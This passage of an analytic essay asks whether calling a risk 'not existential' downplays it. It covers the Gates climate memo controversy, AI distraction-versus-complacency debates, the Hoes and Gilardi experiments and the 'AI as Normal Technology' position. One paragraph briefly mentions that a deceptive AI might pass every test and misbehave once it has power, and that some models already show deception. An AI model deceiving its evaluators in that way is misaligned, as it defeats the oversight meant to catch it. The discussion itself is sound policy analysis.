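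The theory still counts each living person in full, so it treats a billion deaths as no less terrible than any other theory that adds up lives does. But it lets other things outweigh those deaths more easily. It is therefore unfair to tell a longtermist "you think these people don't matter," though "you would let them die for a small reduction in the risk of extinction" may be accurate. Some longtermists would reject that trade because they think morality also forbids certain ways of pursuing a good result.

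The suspicion is unfair if it rests only on the speaker saying that a danger is not existential. The speaker may be reporting an estimate, as Tallinn was, or may favour other causes because those are neglected. A listener can ask whether the speaker would still pay to prevent the disaster if humanity were certain to recover from it. Shulman and Thornley's calculation gives a reason to say yes that doesn't depend on future generations. A speaker who would pay nothing, or almost nothing, confirms the suspicion.

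## The Gates climate memo and how others used it

On 28 October 2025, shortly before that year's UN climate conference in Brazil, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in a 17-page memo that climate change "will not lead to humanity's demise". He had already put billions of dollars into clean technology, so he was willing to spend money to prevent a disaster he thought humanity would survive. A day later, Donald Trump cited him in declaring victory over the climate "hoax". Within a week, several well-known climate scientists had accused Gates of attacking a view that scientists don't hold.

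### What Gates wrote

Gates (2025) opens *Three tough truths about climate* by rejecting a "doomsday view", in which climate change will "decimate civilization" within a few decades and nothing matters more than limiting the rise in temperature. He expects warming to do serious harm, above all to the world's poorest people, but not to end humanity. He thinks most places on Earth will remain good to live in for the foreseeable future.

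Gates also writes that the doomsday outlook makes much of the climate community focus too much on near-term emissions goals, and that it is "diverting resources" from better ways to improve life in a warming world. A reader can accept his claim that humanity will survive and still think money spent on those goals is worthwhile.

Gates wrote that some climate advocates might call him a hypocrite because of his carbon footprint, or see the memo as a "sneaky way" of arguing against taking climate change seriously. He responded that climate change is "a very important problem" that the world needs to solve, and that every tenth of a degree of heating prevented is hugely beneficial.

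Most of the memo defends the three truths in its title. The first is that climate change is a serious problem but "will not be the end of civilization". Gates says that the world will probably be 2–3 °C warmer in 2100 than in 1850, and that over ten years the International Energy Agency has cut its forecast of carbon dioxide emissions in 2040 from 50 billion tons to 30 billion. The second is that temperature is a poor measure of progress, because it doesn't show whether a family can afford food after a drought. The third is that health and prosperity are the best defence against climate change. He cites research in which projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half once poor countries' expected economic growth is included. He ends by asking the conference to make clean technology as cheap as the polluting kind, and to judge every climate project by how cheaply it saves and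 improves lives.

Gates uses "humanity's demise" and "the end of civilization" interchangeably, although people could outlive their civilisation. His evidence that the species will survive is much stronger than his evidence that civilisation will. The philosopher Peter Singer (2025) questions the claim about civilisation in *What Bill Gates Overlooks About Climate Change*. He supposes that civilisation could survive 2.9 °C of warming, the figure for 2100 in Gates's graph, and asks whether the temperature would stop there. He argues that above 2 °C, thawing permafrost, melting ice and a dying Amazon forest become more likely to cause further warming, even after people stop emitting. Singer gives no probability that civilisation would end. But a projection of what will "probably" happen by 2100 can't support an unqualified "will not", and Gates could have said "very unlikely" without weakening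 his case.

Singer quotes Gates's disclaimer but still thinks the statement "must lessen our sense of the urgency" of cutting emissions. "Must" is too strong, since a person who has given up may find new reason to act. But Gates did choose the order that sounds less urgent, putting the serious harm first and the reassurance last both in the sentence about humanity's demise and in his first truth.

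### From the headlines to the "hoax"

The first headlines picked out different parts of the memo. In The New York Times, Gelles's *Bill Gates says climate change ‘will not lead to humanity’s demise’* quoted the sentence about extinction. For the Associated Press, McDermott (2025) led with Gates's new priorities in *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions*. At Fortune, Smith (2025) led with his claim that effort is being misdirected in *Bill Gates says a ‘doomsday’ outlook on climate is driving people to…*. In the trade publication E&E News, the headline of Aton (2025), *Bill Gates soft-pedals on climate in new memo*, accused him of playing the problem down.

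Trump responded the next day by posting "I (WE!) just won the War on the Climate Change Hoax", according to AFP's *Trump declares victory against climate 'hoax' after Bill Gates comments* (2025). He added that Gates had "finally admitted" to being completely wrong, and that it took courage. The memo can't have changed Trump's mind, because a month earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever". But it let him cite a famous climate campaigner, who had published *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster* four years earlier. When a known campaigner concedes something, listeners tend to treat it as a confession, much as people in the stick experiment drew conclusions from a contestant's weak evidence. Trump could hardly have presented the same sentence as an admission if an oil executive had written it.

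Commentators on conservative television went further still. Media Matters, a watchdog openly critical of conservative outlets, collected examples in *Ahead of COP30, right-wing media misrepresented Bill Gates' memo*. On Fox News, Bill Hemmer cited the line about humanity's demise, then said that rising sea levels "just ain't happening". Rob Finnerty of Newsmax told viewers that Gates was now saying climate change is "not real". Greg Gutfeld, also on Fox, took the memo as a sign that people were finally admitting the climate models are fraudulent.

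Gates's disclaimer could keep listeners from inferring that climate change is a minor problem because humanity will survive it, but Finnerty still attributed to him the opposite of what he had written.

Media Matters searched specifically for misuse, so we can't tell from its list how typical these examples were. Some conservative outlets represented Gates's position more fully. A New York Post opinion piece quoted his statement that climate change is a very important problem, and the Washington Examiner's *Gates rebuts that climate change memo is complete reversal for him* (2025) included his reply to Trump.

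Gates gave that reply on 3 November, in an interview in front of about a thousand people at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). According to Axios' *Bill Gates defends contentious climate shift* (2025), he called Trump's post "a gigantic misreading of the memo" and said that his funding for both climate and health was going up. He also said he had not expected to turn "non-believers into believers". Worland's *There's More Than Meets the Eye in Bill Gates's Climate Memo* (2025) reports that before publication Gates told journalists the memo would draw disagreement both from people who think climate is unimportant and from people who think it is apocalyptic and the only cause. Many in the first group instead announced that Gates had come round to their view.

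### "Not wrong", but a straw man

On 4 November, Covering Climate Now, a collaboration of news organisations, hosted an online event for journalists at which four climate scientists discussed the memo (transcript in Covering Climate Now, *The Bill Gates Memo*, 2025). The moderator asked whether Gates was right that climate change will not end humanity. "He's not wrong," said Katharine Hayhoe, chief scientist at the Nature Conservancy. She said she had never seen a scientific paper predicting that climate change would make humans extinct in this century or the next couple. But she called the argument a straw man, because Gates wrote "as if scientists are saying that". She said scientists actually say that suffering increases with each tenth of a degree of warming.

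Daniel Swain, of the University of California, objected to a "false binary" between a world that is fine and the end of humanity. He thought this framing presupposes that anything in between is manageable. Zeke Hausfather, of the research organisation Berkeley Earth, quoted a colleague, Kate Marvel, as saying that "we can do a lot better than not extinct".

Kim Cobb, of Brown University, found it "grossly ironic" that the memo came out as Hurricane Melissa was causing losses in the Caribbean that would last a generation. The storm hit Jamaica on the day the memo was published. The campaigner Bill McKibben made the same complaint on his website, and wrote in *Climate Gates* that insurers first estimated the damage at between 30% and 250% of Jamaica's annual economic output. Even the lower figure would be a national disaster, though it wouldn't affect whether humanity survives.

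Swain's objection fits the memo's opening better than the rest, where Gates warns that people near the equator will face more heat waves, stronger storms and bigger fires, and that most of them won't be able to move away. Swain's deeper disagreement is about how bad warming will be. He expects 2.5–3 °C to be a catastrophe for rich countries as well as poor ones. Gates suggests that some outdoor work will have to pause in the hottest hours, and Swain replied that most people in the affected places work outdoors or in buildings without air conditioning. The two men disagree about the severity of a survivable disaster, and they could have done so without mentioning extinction.

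Gates didn't say whose view he was describing, so it's unclear whether he built a straw man. If he meant climate scientists, Hayhoe is right that he did. Even *Climate Endgame*, which urges researchers to study human extinction, does not predict it. Hausfather writes in The Climate Brink's *On the Gates climate memo* that few people outside "a fringe community of climate doomers" think extinction is realistic.

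The memo describes a doomsday view in which warming will decimate civilisation, and prominent people have said things quite close to that. The broadcaster David Attenborough told the UN climate conference in 2018 that without action "the collapse of our civilizations" was on the horizon (GBH, *David Attenborough warns of collapse of civilizations at U.N. climate meeting*, 2018). The climatologist Michael Mann, who has said he finds it easy to envision such a collapse, responded to the memo by calling climate change "an existential threat". Cobb told the panel that delegates to the UN conferences had used the same phrase for decades. Hausfather thinks some people should be more careful with the phrase.

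None of them quite holds the view that Gates rejects. Attenborough spoke of what would happen without action and gave no date, whereas the doomsday view predicts ruin within a few decades. In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner finds another exaggeration in the last part of that view. He says that little matters more than limiting the rise in temperature, but that Gates chose to attack the much stronger claim that "nothing" does. So the memo misrepresents climate science and overstates the rhetoric of campaigners. It may still fairly describe what some members of the public took from that rhetoric, and the correction is useful to them. Gates could have avoided much of the quarrel by quoting somebody who held the view.

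### The defence

Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, listed the memo's three truths and wrote "I fully agree". Hulme (2025), in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, says that climate change is a real but relative risk, "not existential". He had already argued this in his 2023 book, *Climate Change Isn't Everything*.

Roger Pielke, one of the three researchers who had disputed *Climate Endgame* in 2022, wrote the opinion piece in the New York Post. In *Bill Gates Shakes Up the Climate Discussion*, he agrees with Gates that the most extreme projections have come down. Gates credits cheap clean technology, but Pielke thinks the old scenarios were wrong from the start because they assumed an enormous expansion of coal. He also faults Trump for treating the memo as an ink blot for political messaging, "just like the climate activists".

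Pielke has a point about the activists. Mann (2025), in *Michael Mann to Bill Gates*, says the memo "dismissed the seriousness of the climate crisis", although Gates acknowledged that it was serious in the same sentence where he denied it would end humanity. But Pielke also overstates his case when he suggests that people who reject the first truth might be "today's new climate deniers". His evidence is a consensus that warming will probably stay between 2 and 3 °C this century. Singer and Hausfather worry about what happens if it doesn't. Hausfather calculates that a world apparently heading for 2.7 °C could reach 3.7 °C, or even more than 4 °C, if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

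### The quarrel over money

Much of the anger was about treating climate change as separate from other problems or in competition with them, and had little to do with extinction. In McDermott's report on the first day, the economist Jeffrey Sachs saw "no reason to pit poverty reduction versus climate transformation". Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Gizmodo that Gates had falsely set improving lives against emissions goals. Hayhoe found the content "mostly really great", according to Axios' *How Bill Gates is reframing the climate change debate* (2025), but complained that people treat climate change as one more bucket in a row of problems rather than "the hole in every bucket".

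| Critic | On the claim that humanity will survive | On the claim that climate money has better uses |
|---|---|---|
| Hayhoe | True, but a straw man | Climate change makes poverty and hunger worse, so they are not separate problems |
| Hausfather | True, but "a bit of a straw man" | Rich countries that cut climate spending would not give the savings to the poor |
| Swain | Sets up a false binary | Trade-offs exist in some settings, but money for one problem rarely comes out of the other |
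| Singer | May be false of civilisation | Tolerating 2.9 °C could be far worse for human welfare in the long run |
| Mann | Climate change is an existential threat | It is a myth that the world can't do both |
| Sachs | No comment | The world can afford both |

Hausfather made the most detailed case against the claim about money. The world spent more than two trillion dollars on clean energy in 2024, nearly all of it in middle- and high-income countries that were building their own power plants and buying their own electric cars. He argued that if the United States cut its wind farm subsidies, it would not send the savings to vaccine programmes abroad.

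Gates responded at Caltech by asking, "What world do they live in?" He said that foreign aid budgets often do force a choice between climate and health. He and Hausfather were talking about different budgets. The aid budget is small, and Hausfather agrees that in the poorest countries, cutting emissions should be a lower priority than adaptation and development.

Within that small pot of money, Gates has a strong case. He told reporters that an aid project that spends several million dollars to avoid 10,000 tons of emissions "just doesn't make the cut". Wagner gives a figure of about 0.0002 deaths for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted today, so such a project would prevent about two deaths. At $3 million, it would cost $1.5 million per life saved. Gates cites estimates of less than $5,000 per life for vaccines. To match $5,000, a climate project would have to cut emissions for $1 a ton.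 This comparison counts only deaths and leaves out the many clean-energy projects that now pay for themselves. It also doesn't cover the two trillion dollars, most of which would not have been spent on vaccines anyway.

Because both claims came in one memo, nobody can tell how people would have reacted to either alone. The scientists' words suggest that a memo only about aid budgets would still have angered many of them. Trump and Hemmer seem to have drawn more on the sentence about survival, but a call to move money away from emissions goals would have pleased them too. The hurricane, the coming conference and the author's fame also made the case unusual. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public became less concerned about the climate afterwards. The case shows that opponents of climate action can use such a sentence for their own ends even when the author has plainly disowned their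 reading, but not how often that happens or how many people they persuade.

### Whether a speaker answers for predictable misuse

McKibben concedes that Gates never said what Trump attributed to him, but thinks Gates was wrong to write the memo. If Gates's public relations team didn't anticipate the reaction, McKibben writes, "they should be fired". He assumes they did and were "okay with the entirely predictable result".

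Anyone who blames Gates for the misuse of his memo has to show that he could have foreseen it, that it did harm, and that he could have made his point without inviting it. They also have to believe that people share responsibility for the harm others do with their words when the original speaker could easily have avoided it.

The misuse was foreseeable. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, said in Gelles's report on the memo's release that Gates's words were "bound to be misused" despite his efforts to be clear. That report doesn't mention Trump's post. CNN's climate correspondent, Bill Weir, also predicted that "detractors and denialists" would exploit the memo. Gates expected allies to accuse him of minimising, but he seems not to have expected opponents to congratulate him for it.

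The harm is much harder to establish. Trump had been rolling back green policies since January and would presumably have continued without the memo. If the memo did damage, it was probably through people who trusted Gates but heard about his views only from Trump or Fox.

Gates needed some version of the sentence. If warming were likely to end humanity within decades, it would be strange to worry about the price of vaccines, so anyone comparing the two has to address that belief. But he didn't need to put the sentence on the first page or make it the first of his three truths. Hayhoe compared the memo to an acceptable cake with the wrong icing, and pointed out that far more people see the icing than eat a slice. If one in a hundred people who heard about the memo read it, the disclaimer reached the other ninety-nine only if somebody repeated it to them.

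Trump is responsible for what he posts, but that doesn't settle the objection to McKibben, because two people can be to blame for the same harm. If a driver leaves the keys in an unlocked car outside a school and a teenager takes it and crashes, we blame the teenager and still think the driver was careless. The comparison is a little unfair to Gates, though, because leaving the keys in the car helps nobody, whereas a true statement informs the people who understand it correctly.

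Another objection is that McKibben's standard would silence almost everyone. Fox News could easily clip Hayhoe's "he's not wrong" or Hausfather's remark that Gates "is right to note" that climate change will not end humanity. Hayhoe and Hausfather could both foresee this, and both were right to speak. If foreseeable misuse made it wrong to state the truth, people willing to misquote could decide what everyone else may say. But Hayhoe was answering a journalist's question, while Gates raised the subject himself. He had more control over the wording and timing, and therefore more reason to take care with them.

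McKibben's phrase "okay with" also blurs the difference between accepting a result and wanting it. A doctor who prescribes a drug knowing that it causes nausea accepts the nausea but doesn't want it. If Gates accepted some misuse of the memo in order to help poor countries, he has to show that the benefit outweighed the harm. He is much more to blame if he wanted Trump's approval. McKibben thinks it obvious that Gates framed the memo to appeal to the president, but his only evidence is that other very rich men have courted Trump. Worland, who met Gates just before publication, thought he "almost seemed to relish" the idea of an outcry, which suggests that he wanted attention but not that he wanted Trump's praise.

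I think Gates had a duty to take reasonable care, but not a duty to keep quiet. He largely met it in the memo, although he could have named the people he was arguing against and mentioned extinction later. He did less well afterwards. Swain had at first read parts of the memo sympathetically, but changed his mind when Gates asked in interviews whether his critics really cared about people. Gates rebuked Trump at Caltech five days after the post. By then, Fox and Newsmax had been telling their viewers for most of a week that Gates had changed sides.

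## Why the charge of downplaying runs both ways on AI

In debates about AI, each side accuses the other of downplaying harm, whereas with climate change the accusation is mostly made against people who say it will not end humanity. People who fear extinction from AI say that calling the threat less than existential makes others careless about the worst danger. Their critics say that talk of extinction downplays discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs by making them look trivial.

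The dispute sharpened at the end of May 2023, the month of Hinton's remark on CNN. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed it.

### How warnings might distract

On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered that it was not. They accepted that recent advances might have made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity. But they thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, because AI systems were already doing harm and because people using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and sooner.

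Lazar and colleagues also argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger is further off, as they assumed most signatories believed, they argued that the nearer risks should come first. That second conclusion doesn't always follow, because a danger ten years away is already urgent if the precautions take ten years to build.

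In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued that if extinction becomes a global priority, workers, privacy and biased decisions must get less attention. Their reasons were that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, money spent on one problem can't go to another, and people take cues from each other about what to worry about. They compared rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which could certainly end humanity but gets little funding because it is so improbable.

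The comparison works only if extinction by AI is also very improbable, which the signatories deny. Richards and colleagues also claimed less than their critics sometimes suggest. They wanted research on extinction by AI to continue, and objected only to ranking that risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They did not object to the word "existential" either, since they wrote that climate change might deserve it.

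Other critics focused more on power than on attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Gebru told a conference in June 2023 that the extinction story was a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. That month, an editorial in the journal Nature headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that such talk spurs nations to race each other and lets a few technology executives dominate the discussion. Lazar and colleagues feared that the rules those executives proposed would entrench their own companies.

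All of these critics claim that because people hear so much about extinction, present harms get less concern, money or legislation than they otherwise would.

### How reassurance might breed complacency

The opposite charge also depends on a causal claim that people who hear AI is not an existential risk will support fewer precautions than the danger warrants, making a catastrophe more likely. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, criticises the Nature editorial for trying to push aside the question of extinction.

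The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the approach of superintelligence, similarly objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to classing some dangers as "speculative risk" and then giving them low priority. Swoboda and colleagues add a reason why complacency could be worse than distraction. If a superintelligent AI does threaten humanity, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly, whereas a government that has neglected biased software can still regulate it later.

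In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) accuses the political left of a different kind of complacency, arguing that it has decided AI is something to hate, mock and ignore, and has ceded the debate to the right. That charge is aimed at people who think AI is mostly hype, and who therefore have little reason to prepare for mass unemployment. Someone who considers AI powerful but survivable has good reason to prepare for it.

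Governments show some sign of complacency. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as overblown, and they moved away from it at the 2025 Paris summit after two years of conferences focused on safety. But they could have done so for many reasons, including a wish to attract AI companies, so the shift doesn't show that reassurances about the risk caused it.

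### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people who read about extinction worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, including 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

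One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. Each headline came with a short opening text. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone or political slant.

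All participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third experiment, they used all three questions.

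The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Researchers who test many hypotheses will find some apparent effects by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards. By the usual standard, an adjusted value below 0.05 counts as a real effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
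| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people more convinced that AI could cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also made people more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it.

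One result points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value narrowly missed the threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the rating was slightly higher instead. The published figures for that experiment imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 points lower to about 0.4 points higher, so a fall as large as 0.42 points is improbable, but a small one is still possible.

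In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. This is strange if "existential" means the end of humanity. It fits the finding by Schubert and colleagues that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad, but a ten-point scale may also be too short to capture the difference between a biased hiring system and human extinction.

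### What the experiment leaves open

Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. That is reasonable as an account of people's opinions, but participants rated each risk separately and could give all of them high scores. Richards and colleagues are arguing about laws, money and researchers' time, where choosing one thing can exclude another.

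Suppose a parliament has time for five AI bills a year, and all five deal with present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it might pass two bills about extinction and only three about present harms. Or the warnings might persuade it to make time for ten AI bills, two about extinction and eight about present harms. In either case, voters could be as worried about bias as before, so we can't use the survey to determine which outcome occurred.

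Participants also read the headlines once and answered immediately, so their answers may be a poor guide to how years of coverage affect people. Presumably few of them were editors, legislators or directors of research funds, whose attention matters most here. The experiments included questions about signing a petition for responsible AI and supporting AI policies, but the article doesn't report the answers.

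The article also doesn't discuss the charge of complacency. One of its graphs allows a partial test because it includes the existential-risk ratings of people who had read only about immediate harms, but Hoes and Gilardi don't comment on that comparison. A direct test would require having another group read that AI is not an existential risk, then asking them which precautions they support.

No comparable experiment seems to have appeared since. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a research overview from September 2026, still describes the distraction claim as contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, regulators' attention or whose expertise is valued.

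Swoboda and colleagues looked at what governments and companies had done, and found little sign that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from AI's other harms. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that extinction warnings caused the boom in AI investment, and think it more likely that ChatGPT led to both the boom and the warnings.

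This evidence shows that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received without the warnings. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so he is hardly neutral. But the paper concedes some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice and abuse from a model's training data helps reduce present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

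Newsom's record is also a problem for people who think the only danger is distraction from other AI risks. He vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might hold back innovation and partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. The second reason resembles the critics' argument that other AI risks deserve more attention. It helped to defeat the bill, as people who worry about complacency would predict. One veto with several motives is weak evidence, though most of the evidence on both sides is also weak.

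### "Normal" technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known attempt to call AI less than existential without calling it minor. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote it, and had also co-written the reply to the extinction statement two years earlier. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which people control and which changed society greatly but over decades. They say at the outset that this is "not to understate its impact".

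In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list harms they think AI is likely to bring or worsen, including mass surveillance, entrenched discrimination, job losses and the decline of democracy. They consider these "unlikely to be existential" but "still extremely serious". If AI is normal technology, they argue, such harms become far more important than the catastrophic ones. So they use their low estimate of extinction risk as a reason to do more about other dangers.

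Kapoor and Narayanan have two main reasons for the low estimate. First, organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it steals them, its owners will switch it off long before it controls a factory. Second, people can limit the damage from any AI by protecting what it might attack, such as computer networks and the laboratories that sell DNA. The main objection is that a deceptive AI might pass every test and misbehave only once it has power. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that some models already show signs of deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that AI can help solve. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their reassurance is narrower than readers might assume.

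"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk. This means that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers thought it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further observations all but ruled that out. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now can show whether one will happen.

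The AI Futures Project objects to giving speculative risks a low priority, and arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose there is a 10% probability that catastrophic misalignment can happen, and a one in five chance that it will if it can. The overall risk is then 2%, the same as the asteroid's. Waiting makes sense if researchers can find out whether such misalignment is possible before anyone builds a dangerous system. If the system might come first, people have to treat the 2% as seriously as a 2% risk of nuclear war. Astronomers knew when the asteroid would arrive, but nobody knows when a dangerous AI system will be built. Kapoor and Narayanan call the risk speculative, but they do want governments to make reducing the uncertainty a leading goal.

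### A label that needed explaining

Readers of the essay often took "normal" to mean "unimportant". A contributor to the online discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* called the phrase "very liable to being misinterpreted", and a review in the legal journal Jotwell predicted "constructive misinterpretation". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the authors' reply in September 2025, says their point was not "nothing to see here, move along". It says *AI as Technology* would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have shown what they were arguing against. It also insists that only in Silicon Valley could anyone consider them sceptics.

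As with "not existential", the speaker rejects an extreme view, and listeners wrongly conclude that he expects very little to happen. Kapoor and Narayanan put their disclaimer in the second sentence of their essay, but many people read only the title.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan presented their position differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation and summed up its outlook in four theses. The first is that advanced AI is "a transformative general-purpose technology". The second adds that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. The other two are that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that society needs many defences against AI's risks, especially resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected harm.

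They also drew a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI company heads and some of the industry's fiercest critics are high on potential and low on obstacles, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. People who mainly want to protect existing jobs and institutions are low on potential and high on obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both. None of their four theses mentions extinction, so they can explain what they expect to happen without first having to rule out other outcomes.

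They have also become more open about what could prove them wrong. In the 2025 essay, they thought gradual automation of AI research was more likely than a sudden moment when AI begins to improve itself without limit. In a note in the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve itself in this way. By November 2026, measuring progress towards such self-improvement had become the first item on their research agenda. They report that in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

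Resilience is also the part of their own programme that complacency could damage most. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues against drastic measures such as restricting which models companies may release, and proposes ways to improve resilience instead. But it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. A minister who remembers only that drastic measures are unnecessary may not invest in resilience either.

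### Gates on the comparison with computers

On 4 December 2026, about a year after his memo on climate change, Bill Gates asked the incoming US Congress to make AI its highest priority. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he writes that AI will soon be much better than people at most tasks, and that there is no limit to how much better it can become. He rejects the argument that AI, like personal computers and the internet, will be transformative but neither radical nor rapid, and calls the comparison "totally misleading".

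The argument Gates rejects covers about half of what Kapoor and Narayanan believe. They do expect change to take decades, but they also call for "dramatic institutional change", which is hard to square with denying that AI is radical. They accept, too, that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Their main disagreement with Gates is over how quickly capable systems will change society. He expects this to happen quickly, while they think laws, habits and organisations will hold the changes back whatever the systems can do.

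*Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the letter's seven steps, which cover the harms that each side accuses the other of neglecting. Gates wants retraining for workers, tax rules that favour employing people, and standards for the AI companions that children use. He also wants companies to share safety evaluations with the government before they release their most advanced models, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. The other two steps concern using AI in government and coordinating AI policy. People can support any of the seven without believing that AI could cause human extinction. But if Congress has time for only two, it will face the choice that Richards and colleagues describe.

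One of Gates's proposals divides the two camps more deeply than the competition for time does. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, reports that Gates would ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. In practice, that would rule out publishing such a model for anyone to download and alter. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose such restrictions. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but would worsen inequality and abuse of power if AI is normal technology. Making AI widely available would reduce those harms, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

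Climate policy rarely presents such a dilemma. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions reduces both the likely damage from warming and the small chance of something far worse, so people who disagree about the risk of extinction can support the same cuts. With AI, someone who says "not existential" may be giving the main reason for opposing a particular law. When that happens, listeners who support the law are right to think the disagreement is about more than wording.

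### A forecast that experts dispute

The best-known estimates for climate change all put humanity's chance of surviving at around 99.9% or higher. Estimates for AI vary enough to affect whether calling the risk less than existential downplays it. Ord puts the risk over the next century at one in ten, while Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is far higher than the risk people accept when they board a plane.

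*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts that safety researchers use. Learning about the arguments might make people worry, or people who already worry might be more likely to read about them.

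The published research doesn't settle the question either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many of the claims bold but unsubstantiated. They describe the idea that AI could escape human control as "highly contested". Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

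More research may not bring the two sides together. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, so forecasters have no past cases to check their theories against. Kapoor and Narayanan think experts are unlikely to agree because the two sides differ in their basic assumptions and in what they accept as evidence. For example, the AI Futures Project asks Kapoor and Narayanan to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and considers it a weakness that they won't. They reply that such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the Project's assumptions.

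Both sides were still making their case in late 2026. Fried reports that in the week of Gates's letter, Senator Bernie Sanders urged the United States to treat AI as a national emergency, and Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI that poses catastrophic risks. A teachers' union has reason to care about jobs and children, so Weingarten's demand suggests that people can worry about both present harms and catastrophe.

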